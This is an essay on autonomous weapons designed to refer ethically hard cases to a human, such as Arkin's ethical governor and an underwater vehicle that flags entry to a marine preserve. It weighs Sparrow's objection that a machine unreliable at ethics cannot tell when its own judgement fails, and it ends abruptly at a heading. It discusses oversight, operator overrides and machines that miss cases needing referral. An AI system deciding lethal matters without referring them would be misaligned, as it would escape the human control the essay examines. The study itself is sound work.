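# Autonomous weapons that refer hard ethical decisions to a human, and whether a machine can tell when its own judgement is unreliable

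## Autonomous weapons and the judgements the laws of war require

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Critics doubt that any machine can apply the laws of war where fighters and civilians mix, because those laws require moral judgement as well as accurate perception. In reply, some designers propose that the weapon act alone in clear cases and refer ethically difficult ones to a human. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in *Robots and respect* (2016) that if we cannot trust a machine to judge ethics, we cannot trust it to notice when its judgement is unreliable either. The strength of this objection depends on what judgements the laws require.

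### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most influential definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the American forces. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The 2023 definition depends on who selects the individual target. Under the directive, an operator who orders a weapon to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the target, but one who orders it to attack any tank of a certain model has not, because the weapon still has to find a tank of that model.

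Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify possible targets and choose among them without human oversight, and that is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. The first part agrees with the American definition. He adds the second to exclude merely automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. A landmine also "chooses" when to explode, but only in the sense that a pressure sensor sets it off, so it raises no question of judgement.

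Uncertainty about what a weapon will attack can come from the machine or from the world. A weapon may follow a transparent rule and still surprise its users, because they do not know what will drive into the area after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Sparrow also considers uncertainty from the machine, where makers struggle to explain the choices of a system that may have learned its behaviour from data. If users could foresee every choice and every situation, they could do all the moral thinking before launch, and the weapon would have no decisions to refer to a human.

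People in this field also sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop" of decision and attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the usual phrases to the directive's categories:

- **Human in the loop:** the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive calls this semi-autonomous, and it includes "fire and forget" missiles that home in by themselves on a target someone has chosen.
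- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks with no further intervention.

If the human does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop will not attack, but one with a human on the loop will, which is why the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. A weapon that refers hard cases to a human fits none of the three labels for long. It runs with the human out of the loop until it meets a hard case, then puts the human in the loop, and the machine itself determines when to switch.

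### What an attacker has to work out

The laws of war limit how armies may fight, whichever side has the better cause. Lawyers call these rules international humanitarian law, and philosophers discuss the same limits under the name *jus in bello*. Four of the requirements matter most here, and each requires both perception and judgement.

Under the rule of *distinction*, as the ICRC summarises it, attackers may aim only at combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Sparrow points out that a weapon searching for armed men must tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, while moving, in bad light and among clutter. Even if it identifies every rifle correctly, whether the man carrying one is a combatant depends on context, often political context. In many places, men who have no part in the fighting carry guns as a matter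 of honour. Similarly, some towns park decommissioned tanks in playgrounds for children to climb on. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, gives the example in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) of a child crouched by a roadside, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A sharper picture of the child may not rule out any of these possibilities.

*Proportionality* concerns the civilians whom an attack on a lawful target will harm. The rule, as Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck state it in their work on customary law, forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Estimating that harm takes perception, such as counting the people in a courtyard, and prediction, such as estimating how many of them a given bomb would kill. Machines may do the prediction well. The military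 advantage is much harder to estimate. According to Sparrow, it depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other means are available, what happens if nobody attacks now, and how likely a second chance is. Someone must then decide whether the harm outweighs the advantage, and the law doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. Even with a perfect count of civilians, a machine would need a threshold for excessive harm, which experts have variously set at harm that would shock the conscience, harm that is clearly unreasonable, and harm that is just unreasonable.

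*Necessity* forbids needless destruction even when no civilians are nearby. To apply this rule, a weapon must perceive what is there and judge whether something less destructive would achieve the same end. That judgement requires some understanding of the wider battle and of what the enemy will probably do next.

The fourth requirement protects people who are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". By the ICRC's definition, this covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. *Twenty seconds to comply* (Sparrow 2015), an earlier paper on surrender, separates perception from the reading of intentions. Picking out enemy soldiers in a scene is a perceptual task, and so is the harder one of seeing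 that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up. The weapon would also have to read their intentions, because signs of surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit, and soldiers sometimes fake them. A weapon that accepted every raised hand as a surrender would be easy to fool, because its targets could put their hands up whenever it appeared and pick up their guns once it had gone.

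Perception and judgement cannot be cleanly separated. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari divides the legal duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one that was classified. He argues that these steps mix fact and law throughout. He illustrates the last step with a category of mobile rocket launchers. Even if every launcher in the category is a lawful target, the attacker must still confirm that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher.

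Even a rough line is useful, though, because it explains why some autonomous weapons already work. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy air-defence signatures, and dives on a match. It aborts if the radar stops transmitting. As the Lieber Institute piece describes it, humans have decided in advance that active hostile radars are military objectives, have built the library, and have fixed how good a match must be. So people make the legal judgement once, for a whole category, and leave mostly perception to the machine. This works for radars because one active enemy air-defence radar has much the same legal status as the next, whereas the legal status of men with rifles varies. Even for radars, nobody can assess the harm to a target's surroundings before the weapon has found the target.

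### The soldier lying still

Sparrow describes a case in which perception and judgement are especially hard to separate. A soldier lying motionless, away from his comrades, may be unconscious and gravely wounded. The law would then protect him, even though he has given no sign of surrender and may have had no chance to give one. But he could look almost the same to a computer if he were lying in ambush, which would make him a lawful target.

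Much of the difficulty here is in establishing plain facts, such as whether there is blood, where the man's weapon is, and whether he has moved in the last ten minutes. Better sensors would help with all of this, and a machine might come to see more than a human can. But Sparrow argues that people often interpret such scenes using context and what they expect others to do. A man lying alone where a shell landed an hour ago is probably a casualty, while one lying behind a wall above a road, with a convoy due, probably isn't.

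Suppose that all the looking is done and there is still a one-in-three chance that he is wounded. Sensor readings can't settle whether anyone may shoot. That depends on how the wrongful killing of a helpless man weighs against the lives an ambusher might take, and on whether there is time for someone to go and check. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Sparrow quotes in his paper on surrender, also leaves room for judgement here. It protects a person who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. The word "should" sets a standard of reasonable care, and reasonable people can disagree about how to apply it when the chance is one in three.

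A weapon could therefore make more than one kind of error about this soldier. It could misjudge the odds, putting them at one in fifty when they are one in three. It could also estimate the odds correctly but be wrong about what they permit, and improving its estimates would not fix that error.

### Why anyone would let a machine decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known moral case for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects machines to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and he considers soldiers' conduct a low standard.

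Arkin argues that a soldier who waits to make sure the man lying still is not an ambusher may be killed, which pushes soldiers towards shooting first. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire or move closer for a better look, and if the man does attack, the army loses a machine. This works less well when troops are following behind, because waiting then puts their lives at risk. Arkin adds that engineers can build robots without the fear, anger and frustration that lead people to commit crimes in war, that robots will have better sensors, and that they can combine information from many sources faster than a person could. He also hopes that robots can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to the story they already believe. He says this probably played a part in 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner.

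For the conduct of soldiers he relies on a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General's Office of soldiers and Marines deployed to Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% held that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. A less-discussed finding matters more here because it concerns people who recognised that they were in a hard case. Although all of them reported having had ethical training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

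In August 2009, Ramos was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. All his information agreed, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that humans must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, with machines advising them. He thinks that a system flagging contradictions in the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome that day. His account still partly supports Arkin, because an experienced officer with good information felt no doubt when doubt would have helped.

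None of this yet shows that machines would do better. Arkin compares the soldiers described in surveys with robots he hopes to build, and his own list of unsolved problems includes telling combatants from noncombatants and turning the laws of war into something a machine can reason with. Sparrow also rejects the conduct of actual soldiers as the standard for judging machines. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Arkin's argument succeeds once the machines are good enough if only the number of civilian deaths matters morally, but it may still fail if each civilian has a claim against careless killing.

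Armed forces also have reasons to want autonomous weapons that do not depend on how well soldiers behave. Remotely piloted aircraft send large amounts of data through satellites and radio links, so bandwidth limits how many of them an army can fly, and an enemy can jam the links or destroy the satellites. Submarines have to keep radio silence in combat, which makes it almost impossible to steer one remotely. In air combat, victory may depend on decisions made within seconds. Human operators are expensive to train and pay, and on long flights they get tired and bored and make mistakes. Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, lists all of these pressures and takes them seriously. The pressures have continued since he wrote. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the Pentagon was pressing ahead with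 a new command for autonomous warfare, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

Sparrow doubts that autonomous weapons could lawfully fight insurgents or infantry in a city for the foreseeable future. But he accepts that they might distinguish lawful targets reliably, perhaps more reliably than people, when used against submarines, aircraft, tanks or air defences within a set area. Ramos draws nearly the same boundary, between combat in the open sky and combat in the streets.

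Keeping weapons on the easy side of that boundary avoids many hard cases, but not all. A warship with its guns destroyed, or so badly holed that the whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, is no longer a threat, but Sparrow notes that it may look the same on radar and infrared as a ship ready to fight. A designer who foresees such cases can trust the system to judge them, program it to break off, or have it return control to a human along with its sensor data. Returning control seems to be the way to keep most of the benefits of autonomy while leaving the moral judgement to people, but it works only if a machine that handles most cases well can also identify the ones it doesn't.

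## Designs in which the weapon refers a decision to a human

A weapon that refers hard cases to a human needs a trigger, which is the condition that makes it stop and refer, and a default, which is what it does if no human answers in time. Engineers and philosophers have published several such designs since the late 2000s. Some require the machine to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, while others only require it to detect that it has reached a line on a chart, so Sparrow's objection does not apply equally to all of them.

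### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin, who argues that robots could behave better in war than soldiers do, has also designed software to make them obey the laws of war. He calls its central part the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Every proposal to use lethal force must pass through the governor, which can allow the attack, block it, or change the weapon or the aim.

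Arkin's governor works from a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. The prohibitions come mostly from the laws of war and stay the same from one mission to the next. The obligations come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops on a given mission should use force. Arkin requires an obligation to attack as well as the absence of any prohibition, so a robot under his governor would never kill someone merely because no rule forbade it.

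When a proposal arrives, the governor goes through four checks:

1. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The robot's perception software puts each possible target into a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a certainty λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class, and the robot may attack only if λ reaches τ. If λ falls short, the robot can manoeuvre to get a better look.
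2. It checks the prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. A single breach blocks the attack.
3. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires an attack on this target, the robot does not fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that will probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. If every combination breaks a prohibition, or does too much harm for a target of this importance, the governor blocks the attack.

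When an attack is blocked, the robot holds fire by default and resumes its mission. The operator and the robot's planning software receive a message naming the constraint that the attack would have broken.

Arkin's team ran the governor on a simulated drone hunting enemy troops and vehicles. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral. The control software proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone has orders to attack convoys and finds one with a hospital on one side, a full apartment building on another, and a taxi parked nearby. The governor rejects the release points that would damage the hospital or the apartments, and finds one for a 500-pound bomb that spares both but may kill the people in the taxi. It then permits the attack without referring the decision to the operator.

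The taxi is the morally harder case. Under the rule of proportionality, the attack is forbidden if those deaths would be excessive, and the governor uses a table to decide whether they would be. The table has five levels of military importance and four levels of collateral damage. It permits no collateral damage at the lowest level of importance, a little at the second, where the convoy falls, and a lot at the fifth. Arkin's team made these values up for the demonstration, but for a real weapon somebody would have to fill in such a table before anyone knew about the taxi. The governor thus alerts a human to the cemetery, which a clear rule has already settled, but decides about the taxi without alerting anyone.

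The first check has a different weakness. Arkin says that the whole design assumes the system can identify targets accurately and measure its uncertainty soundly, despite the confusion of battle. A soldier lying still may be wounded or waiting in ambush. If a target has surrendered or been hurt, the governor is designed to signal friendly troops to take him prisoner, but this works for the wounded soldier only if the perception software classifies him as hurt. If the software labels him a combatant with high certainty, he passes the first check and no prohibition protects him.

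### Overruling the governor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a responsibility advisor, a companion to the governor that makes clear which person answers for what the robot does. Before a mission, it checks who the operator is and when he last trained. The operator chooses a mission, reads a plain-language description of each obligation to use force, along with relevant past cases, and accepts the obligations one by one. He also reads any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility.

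During the mission, an operator can override the governor's decision to permit or block an attack. If the governor has permitted an attack, the operator can immediately withdraw the weapon's permission to fire by pressing a control on the console. Overriding a block takes much longer. The operator sees an explanation of every prohibition that the attack might break and must check them off one by one. Two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior, must then enter separate codes, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

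The asymmetry makes sense because an army can often repeat an attack that someone wrongly stopped, but it cannot undo a killing. Arkin and colleagues base their case for allowing the riskier override on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a leader may break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and must carry the guilt for it. But they do not recommend this override in general, and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the robot can err only by not firing.

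The override lets two humans decide whether a blocked attack should go ahead. Without it, the operator would still receive a message about the attack, but nobody could approve it, so the governor would have a veto. A veto protects civilians from forbidden attacks, but it does not serve the purpose of referral, which is to get a human decision where the machine's own may be wrong.

Arkin and colleagues had built part of the advisor when they reported on it. In their test, an experimenter played a new user and tried to set up two missions, one modelled on a decision by American forces in 2006 not to bomb a Taliban funeral. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. The team left it to further experiments to test whether people who read such screens obey the law better than people who don't, which is the more important question.

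### Underwater vehicles and the marine preserve

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) at the US Naval Postgraduate School wanted to avoid machine moral reasoning altogether. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, they argue that military units already act lawfully under loose supervision by following clear orders, and that an unmanned vehicle could do the same. They divide the control of an underwater vehicle into three levels, similar to the roles in a submarine's crew. The lowest level of software works the rudder and diving planes. The middle level, like the officer on watch, carries out tasks such as searching an area and keeps track of the surroundings. The top level, like the captain, chooses the next task, and the only information it receives from below is whether the last task succeeded.

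This lets the group write a mission as a finite state machine, a fixed set of stages with a rule for which stage follows each outcome. In their standard example, the vehicle searches Area A. If the search succeeds, it takes a water sample there; if not, it searches Area B. If it cannot get the sample, it heads home. After searching Area B, it meets a second vehicle, whatever it has found, and then returns. That mission has only eighteen possible sequences of success and failure, so an officer can check every one before launch and sign off on the mission. The group regards this as a condition of legal responsibility, since an officer can hardly answer for orders whose consequences he could not trace.

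Ethical rules are constraints on each task, such as confirming that the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. Each constraint must have a yes-or-no answer, which can come from a supervising human, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors. In the 2013 version, violating a constraint counts as failing the task. Searching an area and finding nothing also counts as failure, so the mission sends that vehicle to the same next stage as one that was not allowed to enter. The group therefore proposed a third outcome for ethical violations. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) adopts this outcome, so that planners can send a vehicle on to the next area after a fruitless search but have it do something else after a violation.

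The 2013 paper gives a case in which the vehicle should refer a decision to a human. The vehicle is following an enemy submarine, which tries to escape by illegally entering a protected marine area. The planners might, for example, have required the vehicle to stay outside the preserve, which it can check by comparing its position and course with a boundary on its chart. Once following the submarine would break that constraint, the vehicle stops the pursuit. Depending on how the planners wrote the mission, it then either abandons the mission and returns to base, or flags the decision to command, as a human submarine captain might. The commander can then weigh entering the preserve against losing the submarine, and takes responsibility for the choice.

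The vehicle only has to determine its own position, without weighing any of this. The case suits a machine because somebody has already turned the hard question into one about location. Brutzman and colleagues chose the underwater world partly because it has so few civilians and because charts show most of what lies on the seabed. This advantage disappears if, for example, the submarine is so badly damaged that its crew can no longer fight. A planner could write "Is the target still a threat?" as a yes-or-no constraint, but the answer is not on any chart. The group requires every such question to have a determinable answer, which would either exclude this one or leave it to a human.

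The group tested the logic of the missions. In one test, a person at a keyboard stood in for the vehicle. The program gave the command to search Area A and requested confirmation that the search would be ethical. When the tester typed "no", the program moved to Area B, and after a second "no" it aborted the mission. The group also ran missions in a simulator that models the physics of the vehicle and its surroundings, including one in which the vehicle planned a route around forbidden areas. Two of the group's real vehicles, Phoenix and Aries, carried out missions in Monterey Bay, but without this mechanism for handling ethical violations. The keyboard test shows that a "no" leads to the right next step, but it cannot show that a vehicle at sea would produce a "no" when it should.

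Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2022. Their planning software can check a mission before launch and reject it if it includes a constraint that the chosen vehicle cannot recognise. But people enter the list of what each vehicle can recognise, so the software verifies only that someone has said the vehicle can recognise a constraint, not that it can. They explicitly assume that a robot can tell when it is about to breach an ethical constraint, and that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities.

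They also mention requiring the vehicle to consult a human commander before any use of lethal force, which would avoid much of the difficulty. To follow this rule, the vehicle has to detect only that it is about to fire, not whether the case is hard. BAE Systems planned a field test of this kind for Taranis, an experimental British drone, which would fly a set route, identify a target, and then seek approval from mission control before attacking. The drawback is that the machine would also refer a great many cases it would have decided correctly, so an army would give up most of what it wanted from autonomy in the use of force.

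### Two views of one scene

Dutch naval research began with the workload of officers in a warship's operations room, who must identify every aircraft and vessel in an area. At busy moments there may be too many. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski at the research organisation TNO, considered what should cause work to pass between officer and machine. De Greef later developed this research into a partnership architecture for advanced weapons, in which human and machine interpret the same scene separately and compare their interpretations.

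Before an operation, the officer and the machine's designers make working agreements that set out what the machine may do and with which objects. The officer might give the machine the radar contacts that are easy to identify and keep the ambiguous ones. The agreements set a minimum and a maximum for how much the machine does by itself, so that it cannot gradually take over decisions that people meant to keep.

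During the operation, the machine independently interprets every object, including those the officer is dealing with. The system stores its interpretation and the officer's side by side. Where they differ, the officer can compare the reasons for each, and the machine can point out facts he may have missed. He stays in charge of the decision. Such a comparison might have helped aboard the *Vincennes*, if Arkin is right about what misled its crew.

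De Greef's team tested the working agreements with eight naval officers in a realistic command-and-control environment. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports an overall efficiency effect of 60% and no negative side effects. The officers liked the agreements, especially when they had to decide under pressure, and were relieved to leave the easier work to the machine. Some did not fully agree with the machine's interpretation of the scene but said they understood and respected it.

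Eight officers is a small group, and efficiency is not the same as catching moral mistakes. De Greef infers the ethical benefit, reasoning that an officer with less routine work is under less stress and that the machine's separate assessment gives him a chance to notice what he has overlooked. Both are plausible, but the second depends on how the officer responds when the machine's assessment differs from his own. He may respect it and still ignore it, or give in to it too readily.

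Adaptive automation can also conflict with referral, because it gives the machine more work when the human has too much, whereas referral gives the human more work when the case is hard. In battle, both may happen at once. A sudden attack by many unfamiliar craft would overload the officer and produce many ambiguous contacts, and in a system with both mechanisms, one would tend to assign the same decisions to the machine and the other to the officer. Working agreements settle the conflict by always reserving certain objects for the human, but the overloaded officer must then still deal with those objects.

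### A care robot with rules for calling a nurse

Some recent work on enforcing ethical rules while a machine is running uses civilian robots, where the stakes are lower and the rules are easier to inspect. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) sets out nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with their exercises and diet. A separate program monitors the conditions named in the rules and, when a rule applies, sends the robot the required action, which overrides whatever the robot had planned.

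Several of the rules refer a decision to a person. If a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks permission to leave the door open, and if the patient refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse. If a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot has five minutes to wake him gently before it must alert a nurse. That rule has a time limit and a fallback, which a weapon would also need, but none of the nine rules covers what the robot should do if the nurse does not come.

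Each rule has the form "if this, then do that, unless something else holds", and the order of the exceptions matters. One rule concerns a patient who is not exercising:

- Normally, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.
- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages him.
- If it has already encouraged him, it finds out through its screen what he wants to do.
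- If the exercises have caused him physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The program checks the conditions in this list in order and stops at the first one that is false. C₀ is "the patient is not exercising", and C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the three exceptions. The robot alerts the nurse only if all four are true. If a patient finishes every repetition and then feels unwell, C₁ is false, so the program never checks C₃, and under this rule the robot shows him the next exercise.

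De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to keep the robot from interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and they say that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program rather than in its ethical rules. That division is reasonable. Still, the example shows how a missed case, a hard case that the machine fails to refer, can arise without any fault in the machine. The relevant condition is on the list, and the software follows the list correctly.

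The tests could not have revealed such a problem. The team generated 750 situations at random, and the program chose the expected action in all of them, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. But the team worked out the expected actions from the same rules, so the tests showed that the program followed the rules and gave little evidence that the rules were good. The team also entered the conditions directly, so the robot did not have to perceive anything. In a separate demonstration, a real ARI robot followed the exercise rule. Four academic experts reviewed the rules, and their comments led the team to rewrite the one about the warm room and add one about patients who complain of being tired. If nine rules for a care robot needed this much revision, rules for city fighting would need far more, partly because the enemy would look for gaps in them.

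### Four kinds of trigger

These designs use four kinds of trigger, and most combine more than one. The table lists the triggers roughly by how much they require the machine to assess itself, starting with the least.

| Trigger | Example | Must the machine assess itself? | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human watches and intervenes | An operator stops an attack from the console | No | The watcher, who must notice the hard case in time |
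| Two assessors disagree | An officer and a machine identify a radar contact differently | No | The second assessor, who must study the same scene independently |
| A rule written beforehand | A vehicle flags its pursuit at the edge of a marine preserve | Not its judgement, but its sensors must be accurate | The authors of the rules, who must foresee the hard cases |
| The machine's own estimate of doubt | The governor holds fire because λ is below τ | Yes | The designers, who must make the estimate reliable, and whoever sets the threshold |

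A weapon supervised by a human watcher doesn't need to recognise when its own judgement is unreliable. But it attacks unless the watcher stops it, so the watcher must stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, and may then have very little time to act. An anti-ship missile that appears on the horizon 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, arrives in 100 seconds, which is why some ships let their last-resort guns fire automatically. If the weapon encounters the motionless soldier while the watcher is looking at another screen, the decision never reaches a human.

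Referring a case when two assessors disagree makes better use of the human, because it directs his attention to the cases that need it. This helps only to the extent that the assessors make different mistakes. An officer and a machine studying the same blurred image of the soldier may both mistake him for an ambusher. In Ramos's firefight in Khowst, all his sources agreed and were wrong. The comparison also takes more work. A machine can assess every object, but an officer who has delegated the easy contacts may not have assessed them, so no disagreement would reveal the ones that only look easy. Replacing the officer with a second machine would avoid the extra work, but two machines trained on similar data could well make the same mistakes.

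When a weapon uses rules to decide what to refer, the people who write them have to identify hard cases during planning rather than on the battlefield, and choose between missed cases and needless referrals. A rule to refer every motionless person would catch the wounded soldier, but it would also send the operator every sleeping sentry and every corpse. Limiting the rule to motionless people with visible blood would produce far fewer referrals, but would miss a man whose wound faced the ground.

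Rules still require some self-assessment. A vehicle can stop at the edge of a preserve only if it can determine its position, and the naval group's later mission orders require it to keep its navigational accuracy within set limits throughout. Engineers can test this modest self-knowledge by comparing the instruments with known positions. The machine needs much more self-knowledge when the condition itself calls for judgement. It can apply "Refer if the target has raised both hands" using what its cameras show, but a machine that could reliably apply "Refer if the target may be sincerely trying to surrender" would already have made most of the moral and interpretive judgements that the referral was supposed to leave to a human.

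Sparrow's objection applies most directly to triggers that rely on the machine's own estimate of doubt. Suppose the governor's threshold for attacking a combatant is 95%, and there is really a one-in-three chance that the soldier is wounded. If the perception software estimates this chance correctly, its certainty that he is a lawful target is about 67%, and the robot holds its fire. If the software puts the chance at one in fifty, its certainty is 98%, which meets the threshold. The error that makes the judgement wrong also prevents the trigger from detecting it. How often this happens depends on how reliably the machine's confidence drops when it is wrong, which engineers can measure for questions of fact. The taxi case raises a different difficulty, because the software could be correctly certain about the convoy, the bomb and the number of passengers, and λ would still not measure whether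 the passengers' deaths were excessive.

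## Sparrow's objection, premise by premise

Sparrow objects to referral in a single paragraph of *Robots and respect*. After arguing that Arkin's ethical governor could not make a robot ethical, he considers two ways of keeping a human available. Arkin had suggested that an operator could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and step in when the robot was about to do something wrong. Brutzman and colleagues, and separately de Greef and Alex Leveringhaus, had suggested that the weapon contact an operator whenever it met a situation its programming could not resolve.

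### The passage on human oversight

Sparrow's practical objection is that a weapon that has to consult a human operator loses two of its main military advantages, its speed and its ability to work where communication links are poor. In an endnote, he concedes that such a weapon would still be useful wherever the links held, because it would need less bandwidth than a remotely piloted one and a single operator could oversee several. The objection is therefore about how much military advantage an army loses by referring decisions.

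His other objection is epistemic. It concerns whether a machine can recognise hard ethical questions, so if it is sound, it applies even when the communication links are perfect and the operator has unlimited time. Sparrow rejects the assumption, made by designers of referral, that noticing an uncertain ethical question is easier than resolving it. He argues that describing the ethical issues, or seeing that a question is difficult or controversial, requires "ethical deliberation at the same level of complexity as the original ethical question". He concludes that if we cannot trust a machine to make ethical judgements reliably, we cannot trust it to identify when its judgements might be unreliable.

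The conclusion does not quite follow from what he has written, because he moves from how complex a task is to how well a machine will do it. With the missing step added, the argument runs:

1. The machine cannot reliably make the ethical judgements that its task requires.
2. Describing what is ethically at stake, or seeing that a question is difficult, takes deliberation as complex as answering the question.
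3. A system that is unreliable at one task is unreliable at any other task of equal complexity.
4. So the machine cannot reliably tell when to refer.

In this form the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### Whether machines can judge ethics

Sparrow gives several reasons for thinking that machines judge ethics badly. Arkin's governor treats ethics as a set of clear rules, ranked by priority in case they clash. Sparrow replies that philosophers' theories are only sketches. They try to systematise the intuitions of well-informed people, which depend so heavily on context that philosophers still disagree about what kind of theory would fit them. Even these simplified theories are hard to apply. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, must predict those results, decide where to stop tracing them, and compare the value of different outcomes.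 A follower of Kant must identify which moral principles apply and settle any conflict between them. Sparrow doubts that a computer could apply either theory without human-level general intelligence, and he is not sure that people can apply consequentialism reliably.

Sparrow thinks a more fundamental barrier is that ethics is "a realm of meanings". Intentionally killing someone is usually murder, but not if both people are combatants in a declared war, if the killer is defending himself, or if a state carries out a sentence after a fair trial. To tell murder from other killing, a machine would have to apply concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice. He adds that even a perfect set of rules for sorting killings would leave out why murder is a great evil, which depends on how it relates to our other moral and emotional responses.

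In a later paper, *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) develops this thought with the example of Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident and has left no instructions. If treatment stops, the father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If it continues, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam enters the details into a phone app that replicates the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it recommends, and sleeps well. Sparrow expects readers to find this shallow, although nobody finds it shallow to let an app calculate compound interest or to trust a mechanic about a noisy engine. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that anyone could in theory do the calculation for you, whereas an ethical dilemma belongs to the person who faces it.

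These arguments could support the claim that a machine cannot be a full moral agent, which understands what it does and can answer for it, or the stronger claim that a machine cannot even behave as such an agent would. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, notes that it is not always clear which claim the sceptics, including Sparrow, are making. Only the claim about behaviour matters for referral, because a weapon that always passed the right cases to a human would do its job even if it did not understand why murder is evil. So the point about meanings supports the first premise only if a machine that lacks understanding also makes more mistakes.

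That is plausible. A machine that has learned patterns from past cases may go wrong in a new case where someone who understood the reasons for the earlier decisions would know what to do. But this is a prediction about performance that people can test.

Sparrow accepts that the limits of machines may change. In his 2015 paper on surrender, he sees no reason in principle why a robot could not recognise a surrender, since humans can, and he expects the difficulty to last for "perhaps the next several decades". He wrote that before language models could discuss a moral problem in fluent prose. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller agrees with sceptics that optimistic forecasts usually come from companies with money at stake, but holds that nobody can know what autonomous weapons will be able to do next year, let alone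 in ten or twenty years. The premise could therefore be true of one weapon but not of its successor.

Some writers have tried to show that the premise will hold however much machines improve. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) works through four increasingly subtle variations on the trolley problem, in which someone must choose who is harmed. The last uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. In the paper's example, one of two options is morally better, but a machine would have to solve the halting problem to know which. The result is correct, but it has little bearing on a soldier lying by a road, because it only rules out a single method that works for every possible program, and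 the questions that arise in battle seldom require one. There is also no good reason to think that a human could always make the choice.

Rejecting the first premise would be an odd way to defend referral, because a designer who adds a trigger has already accepted that the machine will get some ethical decisions wrong. If machines come to judge hard cases as well as a good officer does, Sparrow's objection fails, but most of the need for referral disappears too. The only cases left to refer would be those that people want a human to decide for some other reason, for example so that someone can answer for the decision.

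The designer must specify which cases "reliably" covers, because a machine may make almost no mistakes in easy cases and many in hard ones. Referring hard cases to a human makes sense only for a machine like that, and only if something can tell the hard cases from the easy ones.

### Noticing a hard question and answering it

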